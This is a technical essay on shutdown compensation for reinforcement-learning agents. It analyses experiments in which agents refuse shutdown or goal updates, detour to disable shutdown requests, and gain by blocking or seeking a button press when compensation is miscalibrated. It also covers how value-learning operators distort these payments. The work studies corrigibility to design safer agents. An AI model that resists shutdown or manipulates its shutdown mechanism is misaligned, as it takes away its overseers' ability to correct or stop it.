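Hudson tested the scheme mentioned earlier, which rewards an agent as though it had refused to shut down. A learned critic predicts this reward, which isn't a difference between two values, and the agent gets a bonus if it accepts shutdown. Any error in the prediction is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, so only the bonus affects its choice.

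In one experiment, an agent in a grid world received a reward of 32 for reaching a goal and had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. The bonus for accepting was 8. Hudson trained 64 agents and tested them in two versions of the environment where the request could occur. They accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, nearly every time they received a request. Agents with ordinary training accepted in only 6% and 8% of runs.

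The critic's errors can still affect other choices. The agent can head straight for the goal or first detour to a button that disables the requests. With a discount factor of 0.95, each extra step lowers the value of the goal by 5%. If the critic misses a difference of that size, the agent may take the detour. Hudson measured what the agents did, but not the accuracy of the critic's predictions.

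Some agents in the same experiment received fixed compensation for accepting shutdown. Compensation of 2 had almost no effect. With compensation of 128, four times the reward for the goal, agents accepted in only 9% of runs, although this amount should have made them accept every request and step back onto the tile if no request came. They had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes were apparently too few to change this habit. When excess compensation is above the threshold, seeking a press increases an agent's return, but the agent still has to discover this.

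In Hudson's second experiment, agents received a reward of 1 for each fruit they picked, and picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to update their goal. With compensation of 1 for accepting an update, agents refused about 95% of updates, much as they did with no compensation. With compensation of 64, they accepted nearly all updates, but they often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for one that would trigger an update. They still didn't seek updates as quickly as the compensation justified. Because both amounts were fixed, the results show how learned behaviour responds to compensation that is far too small or too large, but not what effect a critic's own errors would have.

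### A safety penalty made from learned differences

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents with a safety term that is itself a difference between learned values. Their method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

penalty = λ × |Q(s,a) − Q(s, do nothing)|.

Here Q is the action value for an auxiliary goal unrelated to the task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The idea is that destroying things usually changes how well an agent could pursue almost any goal, so a large change in Q is a warning sign.

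The tests used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid. The agents earned reward for tasks such as removing red cells. Damage to green cells did not affect the reward, and the researchers counted it as a side effect. The auxiliary goal came from a network that compressed the agent's view into a single number. A second network learned Q for that goal over a million steps and stayed fixed while the agent learned its task.

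On four tasks, the penalised agents caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects as agents trained by PPO without a penalty. They also earned 11% more reward than the PPO agents on the task with 39%, but less on the task with 63%. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more side effects on two tasks, but usually reduced reward more. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

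Side effects seemed to depend on the quality of the learned values. Giving the auxiliary goal more dimensions made it harder to learn and, in most settings, increased side effects. Turner and colleagues presume that the added dimensions produced a worse Q-function, but they did not check the learned value differences against the true values.

A penalty of this kind tolerates errors that compensation doesn't. It has no single correct size, so the designer can adjust λ until the agent behaves well. Doing nothing always has zero penalty, because both terms are then the same. If an action has no effect, but the difference contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, the absolute value turns that noise into an average penalty of 0.8λ. Noise therefore mostly discourages action, and with a high enough λ the agents stopped moving. Compensation keeps the sign of the error, so an error in one direction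 rewards blocking the button and an error in the other rewards pressing it.

Both terms of the penalty also come from one network, for one goal and in one state, so their errors have a good chance of cancelling. V_N and V_S, by contrast, can belong to different reward functions. Turner and colleagues suggest, for future work, that the agent could directly learn the advantage of each action over doing nothing, instead of subtracting one Q-value from another.

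## What gap-widening methods do to the compensation term

Advantage learning and related operators assign incorrect values to worse actions by design. This is harmless when an agent only has to pick the action with the highest value, but it can distort a payment based on the same values. The effect on the compensation term C depends on whether the designer compares two actions in one critic or the state values of two critics. The operators can also affect the agent later, when it learns from rewards that already include compensation.

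No published work appears to have applied these operators to shutdown compensation. The author calculated the payments and error rates below from published formulas.

### Two actions in one critic

Suppose one critic, trained without compensation, estimates the values of both continuing and complying. C is then the action gap, which for the machine is 100 − 98 = 2. Exact advantage learning with α = 0.9 lowers the stored value of complying to 80, so a designer who reads C directly from the critic sets it to 20, which is 18 too much. If a press has an even chance of happening and interfering reduces the machine's return by 0.1, the machine gains 8.9 by making the press certain. With no compensation, it would gain only 0.9 by blocking the press.

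Multiplying the stored gap by 1 − α restores the correct compensation of 2. For smoothing advantage learning, Gan and colleagues prove a formula that gives a correction factor of (ω − α)/ω, which turns the machine's stored gap of 38 back into 2.

For Munchausen reinforcement learning with α = 0.9, Vieillard and colleagues state that the action gap grows by a factor of 19, but the correct factor is 10. The error is in the last step of their proof, which adds 1 and α/(1 − α) incorrectly. A designer who divided a stored gap of 20 by 19 would set the compensation at 1.05 instead of 2. Neither factor works for the machine under M-DQN, which limits the deduction to 0.9 per update. Its stored gap is then only 2.9, and the designer would have to subtract 0.9 rather than divide.

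### When rescaling fails

The factor 1 − α is correct only once the gap has finished growing. If the stored gap starts at zero and the state values have settled, the rescaled payment after k rounds is 2 × (1 − α^k). At α = 0.9, it is 1.30 after ten rounds and takes 22 rounds to come within 0.2 of the correct amount, 2. That margin is the threshold when the chance of a press is even and the cost is 0.1. At α = 0.99, reaching it takes 230 rounds. In a neural network, the early gaps can also be too wide, as they were with advantage learning in the game *Asterix*.

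Rescaling does even worse if the network can't represent the whole gap. When the correct compensation is 2, an ordinary critic that learns only half of any gap gives 1. Under advantage learning, the same network stores a gap of 1.82, which rescaling reduces to compensation of 0.18. The shortfall grows from 1 to 1.82 because the designer divides by the full expected widening, most of which didn't happen.

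Advantage learning and rescaling leave a constant bias unchanged. The critic that overvalues complying by 3 at every update gives a C of −1 with or without them.

Gap-widening methods do reduce independent noise in C. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.40 and are drawn independently at every update, the share of payments that are off by more than 0.2 falls from 89% for an ordinary critic to 53% at α = 0.9 and about 4% at α = 0.99. But a designer could get the same improvement by averaging an ordinary critic's estimates of C over many rounds.

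Widening the gap and then rescaling it reduces error more than averaging does when a fixed-size error enters after learning, such as when a network is converted to run on a low-power chip. If the gap is widened tenfold, an error of 1 in the stored gap becomes an error of 0.1 in the rescaled compensation term.

### Operators without a constant correction

The consistent Bellman operator widens each gap by a factor that depends on P, the probability that the action leaves the agent in the same state. If P is 0.5 for complying and γ is 0.9, a gap of 2 grows to 2/(1 − 0.45), or about 3.64. To recover the original gap, the designer needs P for that state and action. An estimate of 0.6 gives a payment of 1.67, and 0.4 gives 2.33, so an error of 0.1 in the probability puts the payment off by about 0.33, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2. The correction becomes more sensitive to errors in P as P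 approaches 1. At P = 1, the stored gap is 20, and an estimate of 0.95 gives a payment of 2.9 instead of 2.

Sometimes the designer should keep the wider gap. If the request arrives at every step and a press commits the machine to comply every time, the machine's future after the press really is worth 80. The correct compensation is then 20, the value the consistent operator stores.

Persistent advantage learning doesn't widen the gap by a fixed factor, because it also uses the value of repeating the action in the next state. With α and γ both at 0.9 and a true gap of 2, the machine's stored gap is 2 if complying again in the next state would lose nothing, and 6.5 if the next state has a stored gap of 5. It can be as high as 20.

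Clipped advantage learning, the method of Zhang and colleagues, sometimes allows a correction. With a threshold of c = 0.9 and a lower bound of zero, true gaps of up to 1 settle at ten times their size, so multiplying by 0.1 recovers them. The machine's true gap is 2, and its learned gap keeps cycling between 2 and 10.4, so the same correction gives a compensation term that moves between 0.2 and 1.04. A single reading of 2 could therefore come from a true gap of 0.2 that has settled or from a true gap of 2 at the bottom of its cycle.

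Under the lazy operator, even a stored gap that has stopped changing does not determine the true gap. For example, with α = 0.9, a stored gap of 10 is stable for any true gap between 1 and 10.

Lu and colleagues use random strengths, which make the compensation jump from round to round. Suppose the machine's stored gap is 10 and the latest ordinary estimate is 2. A draw of 1.6 makes the new gap 2 + 1.6 × 10 = 18, while a draw of 0.1 makes it 3. A designer who has recorded the draw can subtract the draw times the old gap, but this recovers only the ordinary estimate of 2, with all its noise.

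For any operator that preserves the optimal state values, the designer can ignore the stored value of complying and recompute it from the state values as the average of r + γV(s′), which for the machine is 8 + 0.9 × 100 = 98. This requires a model of the next step, or a second network trained on those targets. The payment then depends on small differences in V between neighbouring states, so the original estimation problem returns in full.

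### State values from two critics

When shutdown has its own reward function, C is V_N − V_S, and a separate critic estimates each value. Exact advantage learning preserves the optimal state values, so V_N stays at 100, V_S at 98 and C at 2, whatever α each critic uses. Multiplying C by 1 − α would therefore be an error, which at α = 0.9 would reduce C to 0.2.

Widening doesn't directly help in this case either. It may lead to a better policy, but a better policy doesn't by itself make the compensation more accurate. If the machine learns to get more reward after a press, V_S rises and the correct compensation falls, so the critic's estimate has to change too.

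Wider gaps might also reduce maximisation bias, but researchers disagree about this. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that they do, while Kozuno and colleagues argue that advantage learning involves a tradeoff, reaching the exact optimum but tending to overestimate values. Even a real reduction could make the compensation term C less accurate. Suppose both critics overestimate by 5, so that the errors cancel and the compensation is correct at 2. If wider gaps cut the bias to 2 in the normal critic alone, the estimates become 102 and 103, and the compensation becomes −1. The same reduction would help if only the normal critic were biased, perhaps because shutdown leaves a single action and so no maximum to take. The compensation would then fall from 7 to 4.

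Softened operators don't preserve the optimal state values exactly, since they include a bonus for spreading choices evenly. By a bound that Vieillard and colleagues cite, this can raise a state value by up to

(1 − α)τ × ln(number of actions) / (1 − γ).

At M-DQN's settings of α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03, with γ = 0.99 and 18 actions, the limit on the increase is 0.87. If both critics' values rise by similar amounts, most of the increase cancels in C. If the agent has only one action after shutdown, V_S does not rise, and C grows by the full increase in V_N.

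A designer also shouldn't mix methods. The constant by which final values under Munchausen value iteration exceed those under Kozuno and colleagues' softened operator is, as Gan and colleagues prove,

(γ − α)τ × ln(number of actions) / (1 − γ).

With the same settings the constant is 0.78, so if V_N came from the first method and V_S from the second, every compensation term would be 0.78 too high.

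### Learning from compensated rewards

Once rewards include compensation, the relevant gap is the difference in value between leaving the button alone and interfering with it. This gap is zero if compensation is exact and interfering itself loses no reward.

For α below 1, Bellemare and colleagues' conditions keep the final gap between the true gap and 1/(1 − α) times the true gap. Both limits are zero for an exact tie, so the tie remains. A footnote in their paper makes a weaker guarantee, that one of several equally good actions keeps its correct value. Gan and colleagues prove directly that advantage learning and its smoothed version keep every optimal action optimal.

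If blocking the button reduces the return by 0.1 and the payment is correct, leaving the button alone has a value 0.1 higher than blocking it. Advantage learning with α = 0.9 widens this gap to 1. Suppose the critic then has independent errors with a standard deviation of 1% of each value, and the wider gap doesn't make them larger. An ordinary critic ranks blocking first 47% of the time, and the widened one does so 24% of the time. The operator helps here, and it requires only the order of the two values.

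But the operator also widens a preference that comes from an incorrect compensation term. If the compensation is 1.4 too low and the button has an even chance of being pressed, blocking the button is worth 0.6 more than leaving it alone, and advantage learning widens that gap to 6. With the same errors as before, an ordinary critic would leave the button alone by accident about a third of the time, compared with about once in 100,000 times for the critic with the wider gap. The learning rule is working correctly, because blocking does earn more of the reward that the designer specified.

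With advantage learning, the wrong preference also persists for a time after the designer corrects the compensation term. If the correction makes leaving the button alone worth 0.1 more, the ordinary Bellman operator changes the ranking in one round, while advantage learning takes 19 rounds at α = 0.9 and 194 at α = 0.99.

If interfering carries no penalty and learning is exact, correcting the compensation never changes the ranking. Compensation that is 1.4 too low then gives blocking a lead of 7 in the stored values. After the correction, the two actions are equally good and the lead shrinks by a tenth each round. Blocking is still ahead by about 0.04 after 50 rounds, so a greedy agent still blocks the button. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts either action as optimal. Noise might reverse the order.

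Small deliberate offsets grow in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its corrective reward. To make the reward more stable, they suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the value under the new reward function, which adds a small surplus to the compensation. In their setting the switch comes at a known time, so the surplus gives the agent no reason to cause it, but it can give the machine one. With ε = 0.001 the surplus is 0.098, below the threshold of 0.2. With ε = 0.01 it is 0.98, so making a press certain gains 0.39, and the stored gap in favour of doing so is 3.9.

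Hudson's scheme suits these operators better because the designer sets the bonus for accepting an update and the critic only has to rank the other choices. If a detour to disable the requests takes one extra step and loses 1.6, advantage learning with α = 0.9 would store a gap of 16, making the agent less likely to take the detour by mistake.

### Separately stored advantages

Methods that learn the advantage divided by the time step δt avoid the problem of an unknown scale. The designer chooses δt, so multiplying the stored advantage of complying by −δt gives the loss from complying once. This requires the best action to have an advantage of zero, as Deep Advantage Updating ensures. Otherwise the designer has to subtract the stored advantage of complying from that of the best action and multiply the result by δt.

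A press often lasts for many actions. If one reward function scores the whole period, C is the discounted sum of the agent's losses while it complies, with each loss measured against normal behaviour. For example, a machine that acts a hundred times a second and loses 0.02 per action loses about 2 in a second. If the critic understates every loss by 0.001, C is about 0.1 too low. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 typically add up to only about 0.01.

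Rescaling does not reduce the noise in the data. In the moving-position example from Wiltzer and colleagues, measuring the mean gain with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 independent trials at δt = 0.01 and a million at δt = 0.000001, whichever scale the critic uses.

Multiplying the mean of their rescaled superiority by √δt also recovers Q − V. But their trading experiments measured returns, so they don't show whether that mean was accurate enough to set a payment.

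With separate critics for V_N and V_S, the designer subtracts the two state values and doesn't use the advantages at all.

The table below covers the case where C is an action gap in one critic. The noise column compares the rescaled gap with an ordinary estimate, assuming independent errors and using γ = 0.9, P = 0.5, α = 0.9 and ω = 0.95.

| Method | Order preserved with exact updates | Recovering the size of C | Noise reduced |
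|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman operator | All actions | Read directly | No |
| Separate advantages | All actions | Multiply by δt | No |
| Consistent operator | Best action first | Multiply by 1 − γP, which varies | 1.6 times |
| Advantage learning | All actions | Multiply by 1 − α | 4.4 times |
| Smoothing | All actions | Multiply by (ω − α)/ω | 6.2 times |
| Random strength | Best action first, with probability 1 | Only with the recorded draws | No, once recovered |
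| Persistent, clipped and lazy | Best action first | No general constant | Not established |
| M-DQN | Guaranteed only for large enough gaps | Depends on whether the limit on the deduction applies | Yes, for small gaps |

The consistent operator can change the order of the worse actions. An action that loses 2 and nearly always leaves the agent in the same state can rank below one that loses 5 and always moves it to another state.

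### Checks on a learned payment

The most direct check compares the estimated C with returns that the critic has not seen in training. It requires a simulator that can return to the same state. From that state, the designer runs the agent many times without a press, scored by the normal reward, and many times with a press, scored by the shutdown reward. The shutdown scores must exclude the compensation, because a correct compensation would make the difference between the two sets of returns look like zero.

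Comparing the measured difference with a threshold of 0.2 requires a standard error of about 0.1. If returns in each branch have a standard deviation of 10, this takes about 20,000 independent pairs of runs. Using the same random events in both branches can reduce the number, to about 2,000 if the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9.

These runs measure the return of the agent's current policy, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward uses the best value still available under the old reward. A weak policy therefore makes the measured V_N too low, and the agent can appear overcompensated when it is not.

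A dummy button gives an easier test. If pressing it changes neither the reward nor anything else in the world, the correct compensation is zero, so any other value is an error.

The designer should report the absolute error in each state next to k/|p − q|, the threshold above which the machine gains by interfering. A percentage of V_N is not very informative, and an average over states can mislead. *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) similarly notes that a small average loss across states doesn't guarantee that a policy has a small loss in every state. If 99 states have exact payments and one has an overpayment of 5, the average absolute error is only 0.05, but the machine can seek out that state.

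The largest measured overcompensation across many states tends to be too high, because picking the maximum favors states where noise raised the estimate. If the standard error is 0.1 in each of 100 states, the largest measured overcompensation averages 0.25 even when the compensation is exact in every state. The designer should therefore pick the suspicious states from one set of runs and measure them again with another.

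The sign of the error needs a separate test, because averaging more estimates reduces noise but doesn't correct compensation that is consistently too low. The mean signed error should be close to zero both overall and in the states from which the agent can reach the button, where presses are rare and V_S is hardest to learn.

If C comes from a widened gap, the designer can also train one critic with α = 0 and another with α = 0.9, then compare the two values of C after rescaling. The network that learns only half of any gap would give 1 and 0.18, and the difference would show that the correction had failed. The critic that always overvalues complying by 3 would give −1 both times, so the designer could detect its error only by using the held-out returns.
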